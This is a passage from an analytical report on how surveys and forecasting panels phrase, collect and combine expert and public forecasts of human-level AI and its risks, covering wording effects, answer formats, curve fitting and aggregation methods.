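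Grace and colleagues mention two other possibilities in the preprint of their paper, based on testing the questions. One is that people think of physical work when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks. That could explain the answers about surgeons, but not those about AI researchers, who work at desks and whose job got the latest date of the four in 2016.

The other possibility is that respondents take FAOL to require adoption, despite the instruction. This is an easy mistake because "full automation of labor" sounds like an economy in which nobody works, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* makes it too. But if adoption explained the whole gap, respondents would be expecting employers to keep hiring people for about seventy years after machines became better and cheaper at everything. Some delay is plausible, since laws and habits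 change slowly, but seventy years seems too long.

Respondents may also see a difference between a task and a job. AI Impacts asks them when AI will be able to do individual tasks, such as folding laundry, writing a high school history essay and producing a song in the style of a particular artist, each of which has a clear beginning and end. In 2023, respondents gave all but six of the 39 tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. Anyone who pictures "every task" as a longer list of the same kind will find 2047 reasonable. But a job also includes deciding what is worth doing, dealing with whatever comes up and answering for the result, and a person might well doubt that a machine able to do each task on the list could do all of that.

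This explanation fits the AI researcher result best, but it is still a guess, and AI researchers may also just overrate the difficulty of their own job. AI Impacts could test it by giving a third random group the HLMI question with an added clause saying that "every task" includes everything people do in any occupation. If that group's date was close to the FAOL date, the word "task" would be responsible for the gap. AI Impacts could also leave the four named jobs out of the FAOL question for half of the group that gets it, which would measure the effect of naming those jobs first. According to Portfolio, the 2024 researchers still call the reason for the gap unclear.

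### When a new definition changes little

Rewording a definition doesn't always change the answers. Zhang and Dafoe gave the US public one definition in a July 2017 pilot on the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk and another in their main 2018 survey.

GovAI gives the median probabilities for both.

| Years ahead | Pilot: as capable as an average person | Main survey: better than the median person at almost all relevant tasks |
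|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44% | 54% |
| 20 | 62% | 70% |
| 50 | 83% | 88% |

The answers never differ by more than ten percentage points. The pilot definition is, if anything, easier to meet, so it should have produced higher probabilities, but it produced lower ones.

The comparison is decent evidence about these two definitions, but it has some weaknesses. Zhang and Dafoe didn't randomly assign people to the two wordings, and the two samples answered about a year apart. Mechanical Turk workers may also expect less from AI than the general public does, which could have hidden an effect of the wording.

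AI researchers have given a similar result. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a survey from late 2019 in which machines had to do "every or almost every task" that humans can do now. The survey's 50% date was 2060 (AI Impacts lists it as 2059), while the stricter AI Impacts definition gave 2061 in 2016 and 2060 in 2022. The dates were this close even though "almost" should make the definition much easier to meet, because it lets a machine fail at the few hardest tasks. Some of the 2019 respondents were recontacted from the 2016 survey, so a big difference in the respondent pool probably wasn't masking an effect of the wording.

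Perhaps respondents form a picture from the main noun in a question and pay little attention to the qualifications around it. Then "almost", "median" and "feasibility, not adoption" would make little difference, while a change from tasks to occupations could shift answers by decades. A careful footnote probably couldn't make up for the wrong noun. This explanation fits the results, but nobody set out to test it.

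### A threshold that some people think AI has passed

Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers online from October 1 to 9, 2026, using its definition of AGI. Playtech reports the answers as percentages, from which the head counts here are calculated.

| When AGI arrives | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| It already exists | 22.3% | 23 |
| Within two years | 24.3% | 25 |
| In three to five years | 19.4% | 20 |
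| It isn't possible | 3.9% | 4 |
| All other answers | 30.1% | 31 |

If the other 31 all expect AGI in more than five years, the middle respondent expects it in three to five years, or about 2029 to 2031. That is more than ten years earlier than the latest HLMI date, but the two dates are hardly comparable, because a machine could meet the Cybernews definition without being able to wire a house or do so more cheaply than an electrician.

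The 23 people who chose "already exists" were judging whether today's systems fit a description rather than making a forecast. A colleague who agrees with them about exactly what those systems can do might still answer "in three years" because he or she interprets "wide range" of tasks or "well-trained person" more strictly. The poll is therefore partly measuring how people use the word AGI, and no new evidence about AI would settle that disagreement.

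Some respondents also seem not to have settled on a meaning themselves. Only 20 people (19.4%) said that current methods are enough to reach AGI, while 23 said AGI is already here. At least three people therefore think AGI exists but aren't sure that current methods are enough to reach it. More than half of the sample (52.4%) thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough.

The problem would get worse if Cybernews repeated the poll with the same definition. Once more than half of the respondents chose "already exists", the median would be the present day and would stay there whatever happened in AI afterwards. The poll also had only 103 respondents, 44% of them in Europe, so it can't support fine distinctions. Still, if almost a quarter of respondents think the event has already happened, the question's threshold is too low, or too vague, for forecasting.

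LEAP's AGI question deals with the vagueness by having LEAP's own panel decide whether AGI has arrived. Forecasters then know what would settle the question, but they also have to predict how reluctant the panel will be to say that it has.

### Checks for a careful question

Most of these troubles are cheap to catch before a survey goes out. A question about human-level AI should pass the following checks.

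1. It names the people the machine has to match, whether average adults, typical workers or the best in each profession.
2. It gives the scope in terms that someone could count. "Most professions" needs a list of professions, or a share of the workforce.
3. It states outright whether physical work is included. Respondents shouldn't have to infer this from "every task" or "the human brain".
4. It sets a limit on cost, and on speed if that matters.
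5. It picks one stage for the date: the knowledge exists, a leading laboratory could build the machine within a year, the machine exists, someone sells it, or employers have adopted it. The 2005 item fails here because it names the first stage while most readers probably think of the third.
6. Any assumption, such as undisrupted science, appears in every version of the question or in none.
7. A random half of the respondents see the question without the examples that normally come before it, so that the survey-maker can measure what the examples do.
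8. Few people in a trial run think that the event has already happened, and those who do can point to the system they have in mind.
9. A second random group gets a version in different words that should mean the same thing. If the two dates are decades apart, as they have been for tasks and occupations since 2016, the survey-maker publishes both.

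## Asking for years or probabilities, and combining the answers

A survey can ask respondents how likely an event is by a given year (a fixed-years question) or for the year by which it has a given chance of happening (a fixed-probabilities question). In the AI Impacts surveys, one format gives a predicted wait twice as long as the other, even though both describe the same probability curve and so should give the same date.

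### HLMI in 17 years or in 34

AI Impacts randomly assigns half its respondents fixed-years questions and the other half fixed-probabilities questions. Each person keeps the same format throughout to avoid confusion. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that the fixed-probabilities group's forecast reached a 50% chance of HLMI in 17 years (2040), while the fixed-years group's forecast reached it in 34 years (2057). The published date of 2047 combines the two halves, so it depends partly on how many people got each format. Fixed-years questions also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022.

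The difference appears in the raw answers, before anyone fits a curve. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the 2023 medians for each format.

| Event | Fixed-probabilities group: years until 10%, 50% and 90% | Fixed-years group: probability by each horizon |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 5, 20 and 50 years | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 |
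| FAOL | 40, 70 and 100 years | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20, 10% within 50 |

The median fixed-probabilities respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, while the median fixed-years respondent gave it 30%. For FAOL, the groups were fairly close at first, with one reaching 10% at 40 years and the other at 50. The raw answers can't be compared beyond that point, because AI Impacts didn't ask the fixed-years group about dates more than 50 years away.

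The effect also appears for less remote events. The median fixed-years respondent gave a 90% chance that machines could do a retail salesperson's job by 2073. In the group asked for years instead, more than 85% of people said the chance would reach 90% before 2073.

Nobody knows which format is more accurate, and finding out would require comparing both sets of answers with the date when HLMI arrives. Each format has a plausible weakness. Listing 10, 20 and 40 years may suggest that these are the sensible years to consider, and people may space their percentages across whatever range they see. People asked for the year by which HLMI has a 90% chance of arriving may feel silly writing "400 years" and give a smaller number. AI Impacts could test whether the listed years affect answers by giving some of the fixed-years group more distant horizons, such as 20, 50 and 100 years, and checking whether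 their answers for 20 years differ from the rest of the group's.

The split is still useful for following trends, since any bias in a format probably stays similar from one round to the next. Grace and colleagues point out that the 2023 fixed-years group gave 34 years, which is shorter than the 37 years from both groups combined in 2022. The fixed-years group alone would have given more than 37 years in 2022, so the forecasts did move earlier in 2023.

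### The same comparison for a different event

Fixed-years questions don't always produce later dates. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) used both formats in a May 2024 survey that asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning that it perceives or feels things from its own point of view. This is a different event from HLMI, since a machine might be able to do every job without feeling anything, or feel something but be unable to do most jobs. The dates therefore can't be compared with those for HLMI, but the effect of the question format can.

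In the fixed-years format, the median AI researcher gave a 1% chance that such a system already existed, a 25% chance that it would exist by 2034 and a 70% chance by 2100. In the fixed-probabilities format, the median years were 2030 for a 10% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2100 for 90%. Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and found no significant difference between the formats in the year given a 50% chance (p = .882, researchers and the public combined).

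The formats did produce different amounts of confidence. The table gives the AI researchers' median probabilities from the fitted curves.

| By year | Fixed-years group | Fixed-probabilities group |
|---|---|---|
| 2034 | 30% | 12% |
| 2050 | 49% | 50% |
| 2100 | 71% | 90% |

Compared with the other group, the fixed-years group gave the event more than twice the chance of happening within ten years, but also a higher chance of not happening this century. The two groups' 50% years were about the same, so comparing only those years would hide the effect of the format.

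It isn't clear why the format changed the middle date in one survey and the spread in the other. The two surveys asked about different events and named different years. At most, they show that a survey-maker can't correct for the format by adding or subtracting a standard number of years.

### From three answers to a curve

Because the two groups answered different questions, AI Impacts can't simply average their replies. That is why it first fits a gamma curve to each person's three answers. The curve's density (its steepness at time *t*) is:

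*f*(*t*) = *t*^(*k*−1) *e*^(−*t*/*θ*) / (Γ(*k*) *θ*ᵏ)

Here *t* is the number of years from the survey, *k* controls the shape of the curve and *θ* stretches it along the time axis. The denominator is a constant that makes the total probability 1. When *k* = 1, the gamma curve is an exponential curve, and the chance of the event each year, if it has not yet happened, is constant.

A computer searches for the values of *k* and *θ* that minimize the sum of the squared differences between the respondent's three stated probabilities and the fitted ones. For example, a respondent might give the median answers for HLMI, which are 10% at 5 years, 50% at 20 and 90% at 50. With *k* = 1.5 and *θ* = 16.9, the gamma curve gives 10%, 50% and 88% at those years.

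Other answers fit much worse. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can always match two points but usually not three. Adamczewski found that when the curve can't match all three, it tends to match two and largely miss the third, which is always the 10% or the 90% point. One respondent gave HLMI or some other milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%, leaving almost no chance that it would take longer.

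Squared differences are to blame for the worst of this, since they treat an error of ten percentage points as equally bad anywhere on the scale. Adamczewski prefers the log loss, which adds up the following quantity over the three points, with *p* as the stated probability and *q* as the fitted one:

−[*p* log *q* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*)]

This becomes very large if the curve assigns a probability close to 100% to something the respondent doubted. He also tried other standard families of curve, and a flexible one he devised that passes through all three points exactly.

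None of it made much difference to the combined forecast. Adamczewski says he doesn't fully understand why, but averaging probably explains much of it. An error of ten percentage points in one person's curve changes the average of 1,714 curves by only 0.006 points. Even if 15% of the curves were ten points too high in the same year, the average would be only 1.5 points too high. The curves also fit well at the 50% points, which matter most for the headline date. The gamma curve represents some individuals poorly, but it isn't the reason for a date like 2047.

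### Averaging the curves

AI Impacts then averages the curves and reads off the 50% year. Three invented respondents, Dana, Emil and Farah, show what the averaging does. Each has an exponential curve. Dana's 50% year is 10 years away, Emil's is 20 and Farah's is 200, so their probabilities after *t* years are:

Dana: 1 − 2^(−*t*/10)

Emil: 1 − 2^(−*t*/20)

Farah: 1 − 2^(−*t*/200)

The average of the three reaches 50% when

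2^(−*t*/10) + 2^(−*t*/20) + 2^(−*t*/200) = 1.5

which happens at about 25.5 years. By then Dana's probability is 83%, Emil's is 59% and Farah's is 8%. The middle of the three 50% years is Emil's 20, and their mean is about 77.

The choice of method matters even more away from the 50% point.

| Method | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle answer | 6 years | 20 years | 46 years |
| Averaged curve | 7 years | 25.5 years | 150 years |
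| Mean of the years | 25 years | 77 years | 178 years |

The middle answer and the averaged curve are almost the same at 20%, but they are about a century apart at 80%. The average can't reach 80% until Farah's probability is about 40%, which takes 150 years. By then, Dana and Emil are practically certain that the event has happened.

The mean of the years is the worst of the three summaries. In the 2023 survey, the fixed-probabilities group's mean wait until a 50% chance of HLMI was 1,310 years, while the median was 20. For FAOL, the mean was about 784,000 years.

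The averaged curve suits a reader who considers each respondent equally likely to be right. The middle answer is better for describing a typical respondent, because the averaged curve may not resemble anyone's opinion.

### What Adamczewski's reanalysis changed

AI Impacts announced Adamczewski's work in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, so the organisation's "2024 reanalysis" and his report are the same study. His main numerical change was to use the median of the probabilities instead of the mean.

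Taking the median of everyone's probabilities for a given year gives the same combined curve as taking the median of everyone's years for a given probability. Adamczewski suspected that this was a theorem but hadn't proved it. The proof is short for an odd number of steadily rising curves. The median probability in a given year is at least 50% exactly when more than half of the respondents have a probability of at least 50% by then. Those are the respondents whose 50% year is no later than the given year, and they make up more than half exactly when the median 50% year is no later than the given year. The same argument works for any other probability.

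For every milestone plotted, using the median instead of the mean gave lower probabilities for early years and higher ones for late years, and so a more confident forecast. The years by which HLMI and FAOL reached a 50% probability stayed very close to the published ones.

The difference is greatest for FAOL because opinion is so divided. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of respondents with probabilities near zero and another near one. An average of about 50% for those years therefore reflects disagreement between two confident groups, and few respondents were themselves unsure.

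Adamczewski also pooled the answers about HLMI and FAOL, giving each equal weight, to get a single headline forecast. His results are below. (His version of the original FAOL analysis gives 2110 for the 50% year, where the published paper has 2116.)

| Analysis | 20% year | 50% year | 80% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
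| HLMI and FAOL pooled, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The pooled forecast reaches 80% in an earlier year than either original forecast, although it uses the same people's answers. This happens because the median doesn't depend on how far off the most doubtful respondents think human-level AI is.

He argues for pooling because people will quote one number whatever the survey-makers do, and they mostly choose the earlier one, which is for HLMI. In a small sample of 20 articles citing the 2023 survey, he found seven that reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only HLMI, one gave both, and none gave only FAOL.

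If HLMI and FAOL mean different things to respondents, the 2073 date is a compromise between two questions rather than a forecast of any one event, and it would change if AI Impacts gave one of them more weight. Adamczewski replies that AI Impacts already pools the two answer formats, which also produce different results. That is fair, but both formats concern the same event. Publishing the HLMI and FAOL dates side by side seems better, even if journalists then pick one.

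His other recommendation, which is easier to accept, is to report two points on the curve, such as 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103, rather than only the year when the probability reaches 50%. He would also show how far respondents disagree. For 2048, the middle half gave probabilities from 1% to 60%.

Some forecasters favour another method, the geometric mean of odds. A probability *p* corresponds to odds of *p*/(1 − *p*). The method multiplies everyone's odds together, takes the *n*th root for *n* people and converts the result back into a probability. In Adamczewski's example, two people give probabilities of 1% and 10%. The ordinary mean is 5.5%, and this method gives 3.2%. If the 1% falls to 0.1%, the ordinary mean hardly changes, at 5.05%, but this method gives 1.0%, because it gives more weight to probabilities close to 0% or 100%.

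This method is unusable on the raw survey data because many respondents gave probabilities of exactly 0% or 100%, and a single zero makes the combined probability zero however many others disagree. Adamczewski could get an answer only by capping the extreme values, and the result depended heavily on the cap. When he limited every probability to between about 10% and 90%, the method roughly matched the ordinary mean. Using the published averages therefore amounts to assuming that nobody could be more than 90% sure of anything. He considers this too dismissive of extreme answers, given that AI Impacts itself asks people for their 10% and 90% years.

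Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median improves on the mean. That seems right, since the two measure different things about the same set of opinions.

### People who think it will never happen

AI Impacts' method assumes that every respondent thinks the event will happen eventually, because every gamma curve eventually rises to 100%. That isn't true of everyone. The mean for FAOL is enormous because a few people entered extremely large numbers, perhaps to mean "never".

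In the fixed-years format, doubters can answer 0%, and at least 15% of the fixed-years group gave FAOL no chance within 50 years. Someone who answers 0% for all three horizons might expect it in 80 years, in 8,000 or never, so the date assumed for them depends on the fitting method.

How a survey-maker handles such people can matter a lot. Suppose Farah says "never" instead of 200 years. If her curve stays at zero, the average of the three curves passes 50% at 29 years and levels off at 67%, so it never reaches 80%. If the survey-maker drops her from the sample, the average of Dana's and Emil's curves passes 50% at about 14 years, roughly half the wait.

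The median is less sensitive if "never" counts as the latest possible date, as Bainbridge's medians illustrated. Emil's answer of 20 years is still the median in that case. Dropping Farah instead leaves only Dana and Emil, and the median falls to 15 years.

Dreksler and colleagues handled this by asking separately for the chance that AI would never have subjective experience. The median was 10% among AI researchers and 25% among US adults. Someone who gives "never" a 25% chance can't consistently name a year by which AI is 90% likely to have subjective experience, because their probability never gets above 75%. But the fixed-probabilities format had no "never" option, and the median 90% year among US adults was 2075. About half of the adults who named a 90% year must have contradicted their answer to the other question. Dreksler and colleagues warn that the missing option may have made these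 forecasts earlier and less reliable.

### Dates that assume the event happens

Asking separately about "never" suggests a neater way to describe a forecast. Let *π* be the probability that the event happens at all within some period, and let *G*(*t*) be the probability that it has happened by year *t*, assuming that it does happen within the period. The unconditional probability is then:

*F*(*t*) = *π* × *G*(*t*)

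LEAP used this form for its AGI question in 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this would happen, the experts gave a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

For one person who holds all of these views, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 50%, or 40%, and the other dates need the same correction. It is easy to misread 2050 as the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not, and the institute encourages this by leaving the condition out of its heading.

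| By year | If the panel agrees before 2100 | Without that assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The unconditional 50% year is the year when *G* = 0.5/0.8 = 62.5%. That is halfway between 50% and 75%, so a straight line between the published points gives a year halfway between 2050 and 2065, about 2057. The calculation is only approximate for the panel as a whole, because the experts with the median probability may not be the ones with the median year.

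The correction is larger for people who doubt that the event will happen. Someone who gives it a 95% chance before 2100, with the same conditional dates, has an unconditional 50% year of about 2052. At a 55% chance, the 50% year is well after 2065, and below 50% there isn't one this century. All of these people would report 2050 as their conditional median, so readers can't tell from that date alone how sceptical they are.

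It also affects comparisons with other surveys. The US national security practitioners gave their estimate of 2032 without any such assumption, so it should be compared with about 2057, which widens the gap between the two groups from 18 years to 25. AI Impacts' assumption of undisrupted science is different, because a respondent who accepts it can still think that HLMI will never come.

### Asking what the panel will say

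LEAP's AGI question also requires respondents to forecast the panel's verdict. The Forecasting Research Institute went further in its first LEAP survey, in 2025, and had problems.

The survey described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI up to the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks. Respondents then estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's estimate was 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. The institute initially reported these figures as the probabilities that the scenarios would happen.

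In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) objected that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. An election forecaster might expect a candidate to get 55% of the vote but give them a 90% chance of winning. Bouchard also imagined asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain volcano has erupted. Almost all of them will agree, so the figure will be near 0% or 100%, and it is unclear what someone who gives an eruption a 51% chance should answer.

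The best answer depends on how the institute scores the forecasts. If the penalty is the square of the error, the best guess is the probability-weighted average of the possible results, which is 51%. If the penalty is the size of the error, the best guess is the more likely result, which is 100%. Respondents would have to know the scoring rule and work this out in the middle of a long survey.

A pseudonymous writer worked through a fuller case: titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, imagines someone who gives rapid progress a 23% chance but doesn't fully trust the panel. This person thinks the panel's most common choice will be "rapid" with 90% probability if progress really is rapid, and with 20% probability if it isn't. The chance that "rapid" comes out on top is then:

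0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 36%

For the share of votes, suppose 49 of the panel's 57 members would choose "rapid" if progress were rapid, and 11 would if it weren't. (The post gives 13, but its results fit 11.) The same belief then leads to four different numbers.

| What the person estimates | Best answer |
|---|---|
| Chance that progress is rapid | 23% |
| Chance that "rapid" is the panel's most common choice | 36% |
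| Share of the panel choosing "rapid", with squared errors | 35% |
| Share of the panel choosing "rapid", with plain errors | 19% |

According to titotal, LEAP uses squared errors. In that case a respondent's belief *P* and answer *s* have a simple relationship. If *a* is the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" after rapid progress, and *b* is the share that would do so otherwise, then:

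*s* = *P* × *a* + (1 − *P*) × *b*, so *P* = (*s* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*)

The answer equals the belief for everyone only if *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, meaning the panel is unanimous and always right. With titotal's panel, *a* is 86% and *b* is 19%, so a person who answers 23% gives rapid progress only about a 6% chance. Nobody can recover *P* from the published results, because LEAP didn't ask for *a* and *b*.

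All this assumes that people understood the question, but David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, admitted that he had thought it was about the chance of each scenario winning the most votes. The scenarios took up more than three pages, with no reminder of the question at the end. The institute's own report also mixed the questions up, so other participants probably misunderstood too.

The institute corrected the report and the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Introducing LEAP* (2025), which now describes the average expert as predicting that "23% of LEAP panelists will say" progress best matches the rapid scenario. The correction fixes the description of the result, but it can't fix any answers from people who misread the question.

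Its researchers also defended the design, saying they wanted a question they could score. People may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been, but anyone can count the panel's votes. Ezra Karger of the institute added that asking about the panel separates a respondent's own stubbornness from what their peers will say. A respondent who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still give a useful forecast of everyone else's vote. But titotal replies that one number can't separate the two, because a 50% forecast might come from someone who thinks rapid progress is an even bet or from someone who thinks panelists will answer at random.

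AI researchers can also misjudge their peers' forecasts. Dreksler and colleagues asked AI researchers to guess other AI researchers' median answer about when AI with subjective experience will exist. In the fixed-years format, the typical guess was a 50% chance by 2034, twice the true median of 25%. In the fixed-probabilities format, the typical guess for the year with a 50% chance was 2050, which was correct.

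Karger's last defence was that the report had five main findings, each with several pieces of evidence, so one question couldn't undermine the report much. titotal accepts this for the report as a whole. But only a handful of the 18 questions were about AI progress in general, and the scenario question was one of them. The institute had also featured it in the announcement, so people were likely to remember its result.

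Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario had AI able to do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and respondents couldn't choose anything slower. Seeing this labelled "slow" might have nudged people towards expecting faster progress. One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" covers slower progress too, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true. Both may be right, but measuring the nudge would take a second version of the question with a lower starting point.

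To fix this, titotal suggests asking for the probability of each scenario directly, then asking how the panel will vote if that scenario happens. The direct answer shows what experts believe, and the institute can score the forecasts of the vote. LEAP's 2026 AGI question is a partial fix because it asks for a probability, but it still combines a forecast of AI with a forecast of the panel.

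## Asking whether the outcome would be good

Bainbridge's 26 contributors rated the benefit of a brain-equivalent machine from 0 to 10, and the mean was 5.6. Because the scale has nothing below zero, a contributor who thought the machine would be useless had to give the same answer, 0, as one who thought it would kill everyone. Some contributors may instead have treated 5 as neutral and lower numbers as harm. If so, a mean of 5.6 is close to neutral, though most readers would take it to mean "moderately beneficial".

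The mean also doesn't show how much the contributors agreed. If sixteen of them gave a 6 and ten gave a 5, the mean would be 5.6 and nobody would have a strong opinion. The mean would also be 5.6 if fourteen gave a 10, eleven gave a 0 and one gave a 6, but then almost everyone would hold an extreme view. The standard deviation, which measures how far answers typically lie from the mean, is about 0.5 in the first case and 4.9 in the second. Bainbridge could have shown which case was closer to the truth by reporting the standard deviation for each item.

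One respondent might rate the outcome 5 because they expect modest benefits, and another might give the same rating because they see an even chance of paradise and disaster. To tell these views apart, researchers have to ask how likely each kind of outcome is.

### Sharing 100% among five outcomes

Müller and Bostrom asked this in 2012 and 2013. They told respondents to assume that HLMI, by the lower standard of AI that can do most professions, would exist at some point. Respondents then divided 100% probability among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity. The table gives the mean for each group.

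| Group | Extremely good | Good | Neutral | Bad | Extremely bad (existential catastrophe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thessaloniki theorists | 17% | 24% | 23% | 17% | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 28% | 25% | 12% | 12% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 31% | 30% | 20% | 13% | 6% |
| Most-cited authors | 20% | 40% | 19% | 13% | 8% |
| All four | 24% | 28% | 17% | 13% | 18% |

The last two figures in the bottom row add up to 31%, which is where the paper's much-repeated "about one in three" chance of a bad result comes from. The abstract seems to attach this figure to superintelligence, but the question mentioned only HLMI. The AGI group also pulled the combined figures towards its own, as it did with the dates. If the four groups had been weighted equally, the average for existential catastrophe would have been 14%.

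AGI enthusiasts gave catastrophe a higher probability than any other group did, but they also thought an extremely good outcome was more likely than the most-cited authors did. They put 52% on the two extremes together, compared with 28% for the most-cited authors, so their views were more extreme rather than simply more pessimistic. The setting may have contributed, because Müller and Bostrom had held a conference on the impacts and risks of AGI alongside the main conference, and sent out the questionnaire about ten days later.

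Müller and Bostrom reported means here, although they had used medians for the dates. Means have the advantage of adding up to 100%, whereas medians may not, because a different person can be in the middle for each outcome. Grace and colleagues report that in the late-2019 survey of AI researchers described in *Forecasting AI Progress*, the medians from best to worst outcome were 20%, 27%, 16%, 10% and 2%, which add up to only 75%.

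Reducing such a distribution to one score would bring back the problem with Bainbridge's scale. If a survey-maker scored the five outcomes 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, two invented respondents, Greta and Hugo, would get the same score.

| | Extremely good | Good | Neutral | Bad | Extremely bad | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greta | 0% | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0% | 0.3 |
| Hugo | 40% | 10% | 15% | 10% | 25% | 0.3 |

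Greta expects a mildly useful technology, while Hugo gives it a one in four chance of ending in catastrophe. Their scores match only because the scale places extinction no further from neutral than human flourishing. If extinction scored −20 instead, Greta's score would stay at 0.3 and Hugo's would drop to −4.2. Nobody asked respondents how bad extinction would be compared with how good flourishing would be, so a reader who wants a single score has to decide that.

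### What AI researchers expected

The AI Impacts surveys use almost the same five options, with "human extinction" as the example of an extremely bad outcome and rapid growth in human flourishing as the example of an extremely good one. Grace and colleagues found that 68% of the 2,704 people who answered in 2023 thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least 5% to an extremely good one. Sorting researchers into optimists and pessimists therefore leaves out much of what they answered, since 64% of all respondents gave some probability to both extremes.

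| Round | Extremely good, median | Extremely bad, median | Extremely bad, mean | Gave "extremely bad" at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 20% | 5% | | |
| 2022 | 10% | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| 2023 | 10% | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The median probability that respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome did not change between 2016 and 2023. But the probability they gave to an extremely good outcome halved between 2016 and 2022, and the mean for an extremely bad outcome fell by more than a third between 2022 and 2023. The median did not reflect that fall because it does not depend on how high the most worried respondents' estimates are.

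### Three versions of the extinction question

AI Impacts also asks about extinction directly, giving each respondent one of three versions of the question at random. The general version asks for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The second replaces "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third adds "within the next 100 years" to the general version. The 2023 results are below.

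| Version | Respondents | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is one way for AI to cause extinction, so the second version can't describe a more likely event than the first. Yet its median is twice as high, as it also was in 2022. Perhaps naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine. But the doubling exaggerates the difference, because people mostly answer in round numbers. The median is 5% when 47% of respondents answer 10% or more, and it jumps to 10% when 51% do. With samples of this size, that difference of four percentage points could easily be chance.

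The same arithmetic affects the 2024 results. The median on the general version rose from 5% to 10%, but Portfolio gives a mean of 18.3%, only slightly above the 16.2% that *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives for 2023. Across all three versions, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered in 2024 put the risk at 10% or more, compared with about 47% in 2023. Either AI researchers became somewhat more worried, or somewhat more of the worried ones replied. The median doubled, but most researchers' estimates did not. The upper end of the range probably deserves more attention than it gets, since 26% of the 2024 respondents put the risk at 25% or more.

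All of these figures combine the chance of extinction with the chance of disempowerment, which could mean that people survive but permanently lose any say over their future. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace says she worded the question broadly because she was interested in anything that would effectively be the end of humanity. She accepts that nobody can tell how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and some respondents commented that they had other disasters in mind.

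The answers to the two types of question also seem inconsistent. In 2023, the mean probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was 9%, while the mean for extinction or disempowerment was 16.2% among respondents from the same sample. The first question assumes that HLMI will exist, which should, if anything, make its figure higher. One possible explanation is that dividing 100% among several outcomes reminds people of the alternatives, whereas giving a single probability leads them to think only about the disaster. Another is that some respondents don't consider disempowerment extremely bad, since they might expect machines to treat people well while controlling everything.

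### One in twenty, or one in fifteen million

The Forecasting Research Institute found a much larger effect when it changed the answer format. For a report published in 2023, it asked 912 college graduates how likely it was that humans would go extinct by 2100 from any cause. When they answered in percentages, the median was 5%. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample read the odds of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". The median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower, as Bouchard points out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*.

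The first answer makes extinction 15,000 times more likely than the lightning death in the example, and the second makes it 50 times less likely. The graduates probably held neither opinion before they were asked. They may have seen a list of very small numbers and picked one that seemed to fit. On a percentage scale, 5% probably feels just as small.

The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so we can't tell from the result which change mattered. One commenter on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* blamed the examples. Another expected the effect to persist without them, because people mostly see odds in contexts like lotteries and percentages in contexts like elections. Giving some people odds without examples and others percentages with examples would be an inexpensive way to settle the question.

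If AI researchers are as easily swayed, their 5% means very little. Grace has several reasons for thinking they aren't. She argues that someone whose real guess was 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, so it is hard to see how they would get to 5%. But the college graduates could also have written 0% or 1%, and their median was 5%. She assumes that people have a number in mind and round it, but the experiment suggests that many have no number until they see the question.

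Her point about the other answers is better. Many researchers gave 10%, 50% or more, and it would be strange if they had all meant a tiny number. She also notes that researchers who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher figures than the rest. If thinking about the subject led people towards one in a million, this group should have given lower figures. This is decent evidence, though people who were already worried are more likely to have spent time on the subject.

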